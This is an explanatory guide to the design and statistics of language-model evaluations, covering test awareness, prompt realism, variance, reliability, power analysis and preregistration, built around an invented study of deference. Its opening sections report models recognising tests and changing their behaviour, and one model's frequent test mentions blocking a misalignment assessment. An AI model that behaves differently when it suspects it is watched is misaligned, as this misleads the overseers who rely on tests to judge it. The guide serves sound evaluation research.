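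Part of the disagreement may arise because models behave differently depending on the kind of test they identify. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B's compliance rate was 24 to 46 percentage points higher when its reasoning treated requests as a test of ability rather than safety. Studies that count both as "test awareness" could find opposite effects, or none. The uncertainty already has practical consequences. According to Heidari and colleagues, an outside evaluator declined to assess whether one leading model was misaligned because the model mentioned being tested so often.

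### What a designer can do

A good start is to make the materials more realistic by removing answer letters, exam wording and instructions that no user would write. Adding realistic detail to the scenario does not always help, since *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that awareness of being evaluated depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was.

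The most realistic prompts come from real users. Williams and colleagues cut off ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and had a model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of the resulting conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real use. Outsiders rarely have such data, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Estimates based on WildChat of how often models misbehave were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data.

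A *manipulation check* measures whether participants understood an experimental change as the researcher intended. For models, it can also measure whether one condition looks more like a test than another. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) compared preferences that came from the user with preferences that came through a tool. Models mentioned being in a test in 2.7% of the user cases and 0.9% of the tool cases, which could have inflated the measured difference between the two conditions. The difference remained after the researchers removed those answers. Models may still have recognised the test without mentioning it, so a version of Orne's other check is worth adding, in which researchers give the prompts to separate copies of the model and ask what each prompt is for.

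With open models, researchers can also alter the internal activity linked to test recognition. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* (Hua, 2026) used this method to make a specially trained model behave in tests as it did in use. The researchers knew which habit they had to remove from that model, but tests of an ordinary model are usually meant to find out how it behaves in use.

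The most direct check is to compare test results with what happens after release. Williams and colleagues examined 13 cases in which the rate of some forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Their simulations correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 cases, while OpenAI's usual difficult prompts did so in seven. But the simulations also predicted that one kind of deception about tool use would be 21 times rarer in GPT-5.4 than it was, and they would probably miss anything that happens once in ten million conversations. The comparison covers only one company's models, so it is unclear how well the method works on others.

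### Seen and recognised items in the invented study

The deference test would be contaminated if the training data included conversations in which a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia and an assistant corrects them. The fact that Canberra is the capital can appear in the training data, because the test requires the model to know it. Since the Sydney mistake is so well known, the team running the test adds less well-known mistakes, matches them to the well-known ones on accuracy in the no-opinion condition, and keeps its prompts private until the runs are finished.

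The team also puts the questions into ordinary requests, such as a message from someone planning a trip to see the Australian parliament. Separate copies of the model then judge whether each prompt comes from a test. Suppose, with invented figures, that they classify 60% of the prompts in the user condition and 30% in the neighbour condition as tests. If the model is more careful in tests, it will correct the user more often than it would in real use, and the 8-point gap between the conditions will understate its deference. The team should rewrite the prompts until the two classification rates are similar.

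Even then, the model might defer more in real conversations than in either condition. To find out, the team could search WildChat for conversations in which the user states a mistaken belief in passing, have the model write the next reply, and repeat this with the user attributing the belief to a neighbour.

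## Repeatable scores, sample size and statistical analysis

A researcher can collect a thousand answers from a language model in an afternoon. Unlike answers from a thousand people, these are repeated measures of one system, like a thousand reaction times from the same person. They can show precisely how that model behaves, but they don't support a claim about language models in general because they don't show how much models differ.

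### What counts as a participant

Lin distinguishes the *unit of observation*, one answer to one item, from the *experimental unit*, the smallest thing that the researcher samples or manipulates independently. In a comparison of open and commercial models, the experimental unit is the model, so a study with three of each has six units, however many times the researcher runs them. Treating every answer as a separate participant is called *pseudoreplication*, and it makes results look far more certain than they are. Lin advises researchers with fewer than about five models to describe the models they tested and not to generalise beyond them.

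Test items are a sample too, as the psychologist Herbert Clark argued in 1973 about studies of language. Researchers who compared how fast people read nouns and verbs, for example, treated their participants as a sample from a larger population but analysed the words as if there were no others. A few unusually easy nouns could then produce a significant difference that would disappear with another list of words. Clark concluded that researchers who make claims about nouns and verbs in general have to allow for variation between words as well as between people.

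The argument matters even more in a study of one model, where the researcher generalises mainly over items. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applies this argument by distinguishing *benchmark accuracy* from *generalized accuracy*. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on all the questions that could have been in the set. Suppose a model gives the same answers to 200 questions every time and gets 74% right. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 74%, but its generalized accuracy is uncertain by several points because another 200 questions might have been easier or harder. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guide, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy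 but not in generalized accuracy.

Almost nobody draws test questions at random from a real population, so "all the questions that could have been in the set" is partly hypothetical. If the team studying deference takes its questions from quiz websites, its results apply at best to similar questions.

### Where the variation comes from

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, splits the uncertainty in an average score into parts. For one model with an answer key, a simplified version is

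Var(average) = σ²(items)/N + σ²(wordings)/V + σ²(items × wordings)/NV + σ²(runs)/NVR

where N is the number of items, V the number of prompt wordings, R the number of runs of each item under each wording, and each σ² the variance from one source. The third term covers cases in which a wording helps with some items and hurts with others. More runs shrink only the last term. More items don't shrink the second term at all, so a study with a single wording stays uncertain about other wordings however many questions it asks.

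Suppose, using invented figures, that the item variance is 0.12, the run variance is 0.06, the wording variance is 0.0004, and there are no other sources of variance. A study with 200 items, one wording and one run then has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points, so its average will typically miss the true value by about that much. Collecting ten times as many answers reduces the standard error to 3.2 points if the researcher uses ten runs, 2.6 with ten wordings, and 2.2 with 2,000 items.

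The largest source of variation differs from test to test. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key, Messing attributes about 80% of the variance of the average to items and 2.7% to prompt wording. On the safety benchmark AILuminate, where other language models judge the answers, the choice among three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and terms involving judges for 73% in total. Most of the 141 answers were plainly safe, and the judges disagreed about the borderline ones. In Messing's safety and political-ideology examples, standard errors that ignored choices such as the judge or prompt wording were 53–70% too small.

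Repeating runs usually reduces error less than adding new questions or wordings. On MMLU, running every question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same budget first for new questions and then for new wordings. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes only 0.6% to 1.2% of the variance in its scores to differences between whole repeats of a test. But about a quarter of the variance remained unexplained, and some of that probably comes from individual answers changing between runs, which can happen even when the total score is steady.

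### Four checks on reliability

Psychologists measure *test-retest reliability* by giving the same test twice. The equivalent for a model is to run the same prompt in separate conversations with the same settings. If the model has probability p of answering an item correctly, two runs get the same mark with probability p² + (1 − p)². If a model always gets the same 70% of items right, two runs agree on every item. If it has a 70% chance on each item, its average accuracy is the same, but two runs agree on only 0.49 + 0.09 = 58% of items. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) explains that the difference matters because users can work around a fixed set of failures but not around failures that change from run to run. It reports that across 14 models from early 2024 to late 2025, each run five times on every task, accuracy rose steadily while reliability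 improved only marginally.

The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the share of the variance in marks that comes from lasting differences between items. The rest comes from differences between runs. K runs of one item give as much information as K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent answers. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports values of ρ from 0.59 to 0.95 for models on a programming benchmark. At 0.59, ten runs are equivalent to about 1.6 independent answers, and at 0.95 to barely more than one.

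This check is still needed when the temperature is set to zero. Lin points out that answers can still vary because of rounding in the computer's arithmetic or an unannounced update by the provider. Repeated runs can also mislead, because research software sometimes stores a reply and returns it when the same prompt comes up again, which would make any model look perfectly consistent.

**Reworded prompts.** A reliable test gives similar results when the researcher rephrases the prompt without changing what it asks. Psychologists call this *parallel-forms reliability*. One measure is the standard deviation of accuracy across wordings. If the study compares several models, another is Spearman's rank correlation,

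ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(K(K² − 1))

where K is the number of models and d is the change in a model's rank from one wording to the other. If four models keep their order except that the top two swap places, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A complete reversal gives −1. *AlienBench* (2026), which scores how unlike life on Earth a model's imagined creatures are, compared six wordings of its request. The correlations between pairs of wordings ran from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75, so a ranking from any one wording would have been only a rough guide.

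**Internal consistency.** If several items measure one tendency, respondents who score high on one should tend to score high on the others. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. When the items have equal variances, it is

α = kr/(1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of items and r their average correlation. Ten items with an average correlation of 0.2 give an alpha of 0.71, and forty such items give 0.91, so a high alpha may only mean that the test is long. Lin prefers a related statistic, omega, which doesn't assume that every item reflects the tendency equally well. He also warns that a model may answer a whole questionnaire in one conversation and keep its story straight, which raises consistency without improving the measure. And the calculation needs respondents who differ from one another. A study of one model has none, unless the researcher treats runs as people.

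**Agreement between graders.** Two graders who mark nearly everything correct will agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders each mark 90 of 100 replies correct and agree on 88. Chance alone would produce agreement of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so kappa is 0.06/0.18, or 0.33. Kappa is low despite the 88% agreement because each grader marks 10 replies wrong, but only 4 of those are the same replies. Fleiss's kappa extends the measure to more than two graders.

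Language models now often do the grading. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that automated scores be checked against human judgements on a representative sample of answers. Agreement between two judge models can't replace this check, because both may make the same mistake. A judge may also favour one of the models under comparison. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that only adding judges, not adding items, reduces the error from such preferences.

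### How much does wording matter?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each. With a traditional scoring method, which compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the answer options, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether Gemma's written answers matched the answer key, the standard deviation fell to half a point. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

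Most of the apparent sensitivity to wording had therefore come from the scoring. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, a scoring program that recognises equivalent expressions gave rankings about as stable as the model judge's. Human graders also checked 600 answers from each benchmark, covering 50 questions under all 12 templates. On ARC-Challenge, 86% of the questions got the same verdict under every template, compared with only 52% on the much harder GPQA Diamond.

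Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the text of the questions themselves, with typos, odd spacing, extra symbols, irrelevant additions and paraphrases. The table gives the fall in accuracy under the most damaging change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks:

| Kind of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | 6.5 points | 9.3 points |
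| Symbols or spaces around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 |

A single change altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases. These figures are partly due to reporting the worst change of each kind, since the lowest of several noisy scores will fall below the original even if none of the changes has a real effect. Both models also have successors, and GPT-5 might have handled the changes better with more reasoning.

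The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Hua and colleagues varied the instructions around a question and found little effect once the scoring was sound. In *Brittlebench*, paraphrases did little harm to most models, though GPT-5 was a clear exception. Damaging the words themselves did more harm. Both teams used GPT-4o to write the paraphrases, so the prompts may have been tidier than those people would write.

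Romanou and colleagues also report that changes to the prompt can account for up to half of the variance in a model's performance. This figure and Messing's 2.7% measure different things. If a typo makes the model fail one question and pass another, Romanou and colleagues count both changes, whereas Messing measures the change in average accuracy, which here is zero. Romanou and colleagues also ran each prompt only once, so their figure includes any ordinary variation between runs, and they treat it as an upper limit. The deference study compares averages, so Messing's kind of figure is more relevant to it. The team still has good reason to use ten phrasings of the opinion, because nobody has measured how sensitive its own prompts are.

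### Standard errors and related questions

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applied many of these standard statistical methods to language model testing. Miller, of the AI company Anthropic, complained that developers put the highest score in bold without checking whether the lead could be due to chance. Bean and colleagues found that most of the benchmark papers they reviewed also omitted this check.

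For answers marked right or wrong, the standard error of an accuracy p on n independent questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). For an accuracy of 74% on 200 questions, the standard error is 3.1 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured accuracy, which in this example gives a range from about 68% to 80%. If researchers repeated the procedure many times with new questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.

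The standard error formula is unreliable when there are few questions or when scores are near 0% or 100%. It gives a standard error of zero for a model that gets 30 out of 30 right, even though the model could still fail on other questions. The same problem affects tests for rare failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a failure rate of 1% at the 5% level takes 299 prompts without a failure, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05.

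The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, and many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage or translate one problem into many languages. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of its questions wrong. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which count the extra similarity within each group. If the scores within a group are perfectly correlated, the whole group counts as one observation, and if they are unrelated the correction disappears. Miller calculated both kinds for Anthropic's models:

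| Benchmark | What the groups share | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | A passage of text | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H | A passage of text | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM | A problem in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 |

On MGSM, 2,500 questions provided about as much information as 700 independent ones. The correction for RACE-H was small, so sharing a passage doesn't always reduce the information much, but researchers have to calculate the correction to find out.

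Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because doing so can increase the variance of the scores and shift their average. Suppose a model's chance of answering each true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1. If each question is run many times and its results are averaged, the variance across questions is about 1/12. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so every question scores 0 or 1 and the variance is 1/4, however many times the questions are run. If the chances are instead spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, accuracy is 67% at the normal temperature and 75% at zero.

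### The invented pilot

The team studying deference now runs a pilot with 200 questions, asking each one once in the third-party condition and once in the user condition. All of the pilot's figures are invented. Accuracy is lower than in the earlier examples because many of the questions involve less familiar mistakes than the one about Sydney.

| | Correct with user's opinion | Wrong with user's opinion | Total |
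|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with neighbour's opinion | 128 | 20 | 148 (74%) |
| Wrong with neighbour's opinion | 8 | 44 | 52 |
| Total | 136 (68%) | 64 | 200 |

Accuracy is 6 points lower when the wrong opinion is the user's. If the team treated the two conditions as separate samples of questions, it would combine their standard errors of 3.1 and 3.3 points into √(3.1² + 3.3²) = 4.5 points. The 95% interval for the drop in accuracy would run from about −3 to 15 points, which includes zero.

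That analysis throws away the main advantage of the design, which is that the same questions appear in both conditions. Some questions are simply hard, and their difficulty lowers both scores equally. A *paired analysis* works with the difference on each question. The difference is 0 for the 172 questions with the same result in both conditions, +1 for the 20 that the model gets right only with the neighbour's opinion, and −1 for the other 8. The squared differences add up to 28, and the differences themselves to 12, so the standard error is

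√(28 − 12²/200)/200 = √27.28/200 = 0.026

or 2.6 points. The interval now runs from about 1 to 11 points and excludes zero. Another way to see this is to look only at the 28 questions whose result changed. If it made no difference whose opinion it was, each would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split as uneven as 20 to 8 would happen about 3.6% of the time.

Pairing requires no extra data when every question already appears in both conditions. Miller recommends it for comparing models because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which describes a software package for such analyses, also recommends pairing and reporting an interval for the difference itself. Readers can't calculate that interval from separate results such as "74% and 68%, each give or take 6 points".

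The result is still fragile. Suppose the 200 questions came in 40 groups of five, such as five questions from one list of common misconceptions, and the differences within a group had a correlation of 0.1. The standard error would grow by a factor of √(1 + 4 × 0.1), to 3.1 points, and the interval would just include zero. The evidence for the hypothesis is the imbalance between the 20 and the 8, rather than the total of 28 changed answers. Some of those answers would probably have changed if the team had run the same condition twice, and it should do so to find out how many.

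### Mixed-effects models

A paired comparison is enough for one run of each question in two conditions. The main study will have ten phrasings and perhaps several runs, and a *mixed-effects model* can handle these together. For answers marked right or wrong, the team could use

log odds of a correct answer = a + b × user + question + phrasing

where "user" is 1 in the user condition and 0 in the neighbour condition. The quantity b is a *fixed effect*, the one the team wants to estimate. The question and phrasing terms are *random effects*, which treat the questions and phrasings as samples from larger populations, as Clark wanted. The effect of the user's opinion may itself differ between questions, since a model might defer about history but not about chemistry. Lin recommends adding terms that let the effect vary in this way, unless the data are too thin to estimate them.

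Researchers are starting to use these statistical models. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) gives each prompt its own random effect because the same prompts were run under several conditions. Keller and colleagues tried the approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks. They found that it measured generalized accuracy more precisely than simpler methods, provided its extra assumptions held. It can also show differences between benchmarks with similar average scores. According to NIST's summary, language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables of penguins and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the penguin problems, their results varied less between runs of the same question but more between questions.

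Odds ratios are harder to interpret than differences in percentages. In the pilot, a matched-pairs analysis estimates that the odds of a correct answer with the user's opinion are 0.4 times (8/20) the odds with the neighbour's. This sounds much more dramatic than a fall from 74% to 68%, though it describes the same data. The team should report both the odds ratio and the percentages. Even ten phrasings give only a rough idea of how much results vary between phrasings, so the team also can't confidently use the statistical model to generalise from a handful.

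### How many questions the team needs

*Power* is the probability that a study will find a significant result if the effect is real and of a stated size. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions a paired comparison needs. With one run per condition and answers marked right or wrong, it becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (c − δ²)/δ²

where δ is the true difference between conditions and c is the share of questions whose result changes. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the aim of 80% power. In the pilot, c was 28/200, or 14%.

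| True difference | Questions needed for 80% power | Power with 200 questions | Power with 300 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | about 300 | 63% | 80% |
| 4 points | about 680 | 33% | 46% |

Planning for the 6 points the pilot found is risky, because the pilot's interval runs from 1 to 11. The estimate is also more likely to be too high than too low if the team went ahead only because the result looked promising. With 200 questions, a difference has to exceed about 5 points to be significant, so if the true difference is 4 points, every significant pilot in the expected direction will overestimate it. Similarly, the average effect in the Open Science Collaboration's psychology replications was half the size of the original. A team that planned for 6 points when the true difference was 4 would run 300 questions and fail to detect the difference more than half the time.

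It is sounder to base the plan on the smallest difference that would matter. Because a chatbot answers huge numbers of factual questions, the team decides that a fall of 4 points would matter, and plans for 680 questions. This number also depends on the share of results that change, which a pilot of 200 questions can't estimate precisely. If the share is 19% rather than 14%, the team needs about 920 questions. If the questions come in related groups like those described above, it needs about 40% more than that.

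Running each question several times reduces the number of questions needed, but only up to a point. In one of Miller's examples, the smallest difference that a comparison on 198 questions can detect falls from 13.2 points with one run per question to 7.5 points with ten. After that, most of the uncertainty comes from the questions. In Miller's typical case, detecting a difference of 3 points requires about 970 questions even with no variation between runs, and he suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000.

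Official guidance has begun to ask for such planning. The International Network tells evaluators to use power analysis and to weigh the number of items and runs against the cost, though its document covers only tests of ability and not tests of tendencies such as deference. NIST published a draft on automated benchmarks in January 2026, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as preliminary and voluntary. The Princeton researchers objected that the draft treats repeated runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and asked NIST to make them a basic requirement. They have a good case when the question is whether someone can rely on a model for a particular task. But the deference study concerns an average over many questions, so the team would do better to spend most of its budget on writing more questions and to repeat a subset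 of them to measure how much the answers vary.

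## Writing a preregistration for a model evaluation

The team studying deference has settled its design, sample size and analysis, but it could still change them once the answers come in. It could drop a phrasing that produced odd replies, or start counting hedged answers as correct. If the team preregisters the study, it can still make these changes, but readers will see that it made them after looking at the results.

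### How researchers arrive at false positives

When no effect exists, ten independent tests at the 5% level have about a 40% chance of at least one false positive, and twenty have about a 64% chance. Five prompts, two scoring rules and two ways of treating refusals make twenty versions of one experiment. Versions that use the same answers tend to give similar results, so the chance of at least one false positive among these twenty would be lower than 64%, though still above 5%.

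*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes how p-hacking happens with a language model. When the first prompt shows no effect, the researcher rewords it, changes the output format, adjusts the temperature and keeps trying until a result is significant. *P-values* (2016) distinguishes p-hacking from selective reporting, in which sound but non-significant results stay unpublished. It cites evidence that reported p-values fall just below 0.05 more often than the numbers in other ranges would suggest. Selective reporting could explain a shortage of values just above 0.05, but hardly a surplus just below it, so p-hacking is the more likely cause of the surplus.

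A researcher can also change the hypothesis instead of the analysis. *Hypothesising after the results are known*, or HARKing, means presenting a pattern found in the data as though the study had set out to test it. If the deference team found no overall difference but a large one for history questions, it could present the study as a test of deference on history questions. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) adds a variant for language models called PARKing, "Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes", in which the researcher keeps the hypothesis and rewrites the prompt until the model's answers fit it.

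Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken pointed out in 2013 that even a researcher who runs a single analysis can have this problem. Suppose the deference team sees many hedged replies in the user condition and decides to count hedges as incorrect. If the hedges had appeared in the neighbour condition instead, the team might just as reasonably have decided to count a hedge containing the right answer as correct. The team runs one test either way, but its choice of test depends on the data, so the true false-positive rate is above 5%. Gelman and Loken called this the *garden of forking paths*. The team need not intend to deceive anyone, and it may never notice the problem because nobody runs the other analyses.

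Vaccaro (2026) argues in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that experiments on language models are especially vulnerable to selective reporting. A behavioural experiment on a model costs cents per run and leaves nearly every choice open. Vaccaro lists 31 such choices, from the model version to the treatment of outliers. Studies of people also leave many choices open, but each extra version costs money and takes weeks of recruitment. Benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their questions and scoring rules are fixed. Some economists doubt that experiments on models are worth registering at all, because they cost so little to run.

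### One effect under 2,430 specifications

Vaccaro ran a simulation to show how far these choices can move a result. It concerned *anchoring*, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. Vaccaro tested nine models from three families and varied five other things:

- the system prompt, which comes before the conversation and gave the model a human-like persona, an incentive or nothing (three versions)
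- the distance of the anchor (three)
- the way the prompt delivered the anchor (three)
- the question (five)
- whether to exclude outliers (two)

That makes 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 specifications. For each one, Vaccaro calculated an index that is zero when the anchor has no effect and positive when estimates move towards it. People usually score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ran from strongly negative (estimates moved away from the anchor) to above 1. Using defensible designs, one researcher could therefore report human-like anchoring in three models from different families, while another could report none.

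The simulation shows how widely results can vary, but not how often an ordinary study would mislead. Each specification uses only one of the five questions, and a careful researcher wouldn't draw conclusions from one question. Averaging over all five would leave 486 specifications and probably a narrower range. The nine models may also differ in how strongly they anchor, in which case some of the variation reflects real differences between them. Vaccaro offers the simulation as an illustration and takes no position on whether models anchor. Even so, a reader who sees only three of the 2,430 results can't tell how the researcher chose them.

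### What belongs in each field

Many researchers in psychology preregister their studies on AsPredicted, a website with a short form that *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) quotes in full. The form's eight questions cover whether any data exist yet, the hypothesis, the main outcome, the conditions, the analyses, exclusions, sample size and anything else the researchers want to add. A study of a language model also needs fields for the model's version, prompts and settings, because these can all change the result.

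**Hypothesis and outcome.** The hypothesis should name the conditions, the measure and the expected direction. In the outcome field, the researcher states how they will calculate the measure, including any cut-off. For example, a team that rated deference from 0 to 10 would have to state the lowest score at which a reply counts as deferring.

Vaccaro's template requires an exact model identifier, such as `gpt-4-0125-preview`, because "GPT-4" covers several versions. It also requires the date of access, because a provider may change a model without changing its name. For a model with public weights, the researcher states whether the weights have been rounded to save memory and gives a *hash* of the file, a short code that changes if the file changes.

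A preregistration should give prompts word for word, including system prompts and examples. *Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) tried 61 types of prompt on ten models that handle images as well as text, and found that small changes could shift accuracy by up to 15%. That figure is the extreme for certain prompts and models, but a summary such as "we asked the model politely" would allow any of these changes.

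It is safest to register the exact text that the software sends to the model. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, studied *harnesses*, meaning everything around a model that affects its score, such as prompts, length limits and the program that reads the answers. They began with an automatic search for a better harness, which had seemed to improve a small model trained on the biology of ageing. An audit found that the software had been sending the model the correct answer to each question, as though the model had given it earlier in the conversation. Repeating the test had not exposed the fault, because every repeat contained it. A registered prompt template wouldn't have exposed it either, unless someone compared the template with the messages sent.

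**Settings.** The settings to record are the temperature, random seed, length limit, reasoning effort, tools, memory and number of retries. The hardware is also worth recording. When Xu and Chen reran one model on a second graphics processor, 58% of its outputs changed even at temperature zero, though the study's verdicts stayed the same.

The registration should include the test questions or state exactly how the team will select them. Many test sets are already public, but researchers can still usefully register a study on one if they haven't yet seen the outputs and scores. Registration is supposed to happen before the data exist, and Van Miltenburg and colleagues point out that "data" can mean the test set, the model's output or human judgements of that output.

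Publicly registering new questions could put them in some model's training data. The Open Science Framework, a widely used registry, lets researchers keep a registration private for up to four years, and AsPredicted sets no limit. A team can also publish only the hash of its question file and use it later to prove that the questions didn't change.

If a language model scores the replies, the preregistration should specify its version and instructions as precisely as those of the model under test. It should also specify what happens when judges disagree or a judge refuses to give a score.

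**Refusals and unreadable answers.** The treatment of these can decide the result. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model answers 100 questions in each of two conditions:

| | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour's opinion | 74 | 24 | 2 |
| User's opinion | 68 | 22 | 10 |

If refusals count as wrong, accuracy falls from 74% to 68%. If the team excludes them, accuracy is 76% in both conditions (74 of 98 and 68 of 90). Either rule is defensible, so a team that chooses between them after seeing the results can also choose whether to report an effect.

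Unreadable answers were part of the problem in Xu and Chen's case. The search had started from settings that left the model little room to reason, and in a corrected rerun the scoring program could not read any of the 556 answers. The apparent improvement came from answers becoming readable. It also appeared on new questions, so replication alone would have suggested that the model was answering better.

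**Exclusions and sample size.** Exclusion rules should use criteria the team can check without knowing which condition did better. The plan should take its sample size from the power calculation and state when data collection will stop. A researcher who checks the results after each 20% of the questions, and stops as soon as they are significant, has about a 14% chance of a false positive instead of 5%.

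**Analysis and decision rule.** The researcher names the test, the threshold and the result that would count against the hypothesis. Lin also wants a plan for multiple tests. The simplest plan is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, so with an overall threshold of 5% and five tests, each test has to meet a 1% threshold. A study with one primary test doesn't need this correction, provided that it labels everything else as secondary or exploratory.

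Vaccaro's template requires researchers to disclose how many prompts they tried, on which models, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Trying fifteen prompts before settling on one is normal, but the researcher may have kept that prompt because it produced the expected pattern, so readers should know about the other fourteen. The *Preregistration Template from AsPredicted.org* used by the Open Science Framework includes a question about whether any data exist and discourages answering "yes". A team that has run a pilot may be tempted to leave it out to avoid that answer, so it should answer for the main study and describe the pilot separately.

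### Three templates and their purposes

Van Miltenburg and colleagues wrote separate lists of questions for different kinds of paper in natural language processing. Researchers who plan to reproduce an earlier result, for instance, state what would count as success, what margin of error they will accept and how long the original authors have to answer queries. Researchers planning an error analysis write down which errors they expect the system to make and how they will choose outputs to examine. Other lists cover new datasets and literature surveys, where researchers may have no hypothesis but still choose what to include.

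These lists date from before ChatGPT. The list for engineering experiments covers software, hardware, parameter settings and how the data is split into training and test sets, but has no entry for prompts or refusals. Van Miltenburg and colleagues call their forms preliminary, but the forms are still the best starting point for a reproduction or a new dataset, which neither of the later templates treats separately.

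Vaccaro's template is for behavioural experiments on models and AI agents, so it suits the deference study best. Its section on judges would also help anyone who uses one model to mark another.

Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, had a wider purpose. Their protocol covers a whole evaluation project, such as a company's choice between two systems, and they wrote it mainly for small and medium-sized teams. It has six phases:

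1. Set the goals, the criteria for success and the budget, and list the risks.
2. Choose the evaluation methods and the analysis.
3. Write the project plan and register it.
4. Set up the tests, run pilots and collect the data.
5. Analyse the data.
6. Draw conclusions, review the process and register a final report that explains any deviations.

The first phase has no real counterpart in the other two templates. Researchers who test a hypothesis know what they want to find out, but an organisation may commission an evaluation without deciding what result would change its plans.

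One of the protocol's six worked examples concerns an imaginary authority that uses face recognition to search recordings from airports and stations, and must decide whether a new system is better than its current one. Three evaluators have 18 weeks and $100,000. They will test both systems, without tuning either, on 1,000 hours of video and 1,500 faces, ten for each of 150 combinations of gender, age and race. Before collecting data, they send the plan to the police, transport authorities, civil rights organisations and outside experts for comment.

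Such readers could point out two problems in the plan. It lists 360,000 snapshots, one per second, from 1,000 hours of video, but 1,000 hours contain 3.6 million seconds. It also commits the evaluators to estimating every measure with an error below 1%, even within the groups. If a system recognises 90% of people, a sample of ten faces gives a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/10), or 9.5 percentage points. More snapshots of the same ten people would help little if some faces are harder to recognise than others. The evaluators would need far more faces or larger groups, and this would be much easier to fix in week two than in week fourteen.

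The other five examples apply the protocol to completed studies, with some details guessed, so none of the six shows how the protocol works when researchers have to follow a registration in a real project. Carro and colleagues recommend the protocol when results will be used as evidence, as in an audit. They advise against it for purely exploratory work, very short deadlines and routine tests with settled methods.

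The templates also differ on when to run pilots. PREP-Eval puts them after registration and records any resulting changes as amendments. Vaccaro lets researchers run pilots before registration and disclose them. PREP-Eval's order leaves a fuller record, but a team that has never run its prompts will probably have to make many amendments. The deference team has already run its pilot, so it follows Vaccaro.

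### Plans with stages and sets of conditions

A preregistration can allow choices that depend on the data if it states the rule for making them. In Vaccaro's example, researchers plan to give the model more context if its accuracy in a pilot is below 20%, and to switch to harder questions from a reserve set if its accuracy is above 90%.

The deference team could use such a rule for its sample size. Its figure of 680 questions assumes that about 14% of them will have different results in the two conditions. The team could run all 680, have someone count only how many results differ, and add 240 reserve questions if the share is close to 19%. This would not bias the test, because the count doesn't show which condition did better. But the team has written only 680 questions, so it fixes the sample size at 680 and accepts that, if the share is 19%, its chance of detecting a 4-point difference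 would drop from 80% to about 67%.

Researchers can also use the results of one study to form hypotheses and register them for the next. In their second study, Xu and Chen found that two automatically designed harnesses raised a larger model's accuracy by 34 points, from 20% to about 54%. Always giving the same answer would have scored 54%. They had not registered that comparison, so they reported it as a descriptive result. They then registered it as a hypothesis for a third study with other models and benchmarks. On one benchmark, the harnesses beat the constant answer. On another, which they had marked as exploratory beforehand, the harnesses came within 0.7 points of it. If they had stopped after the second study and presented the comparison as a prediction, readers might have expected the same result with other models and benchmarks.

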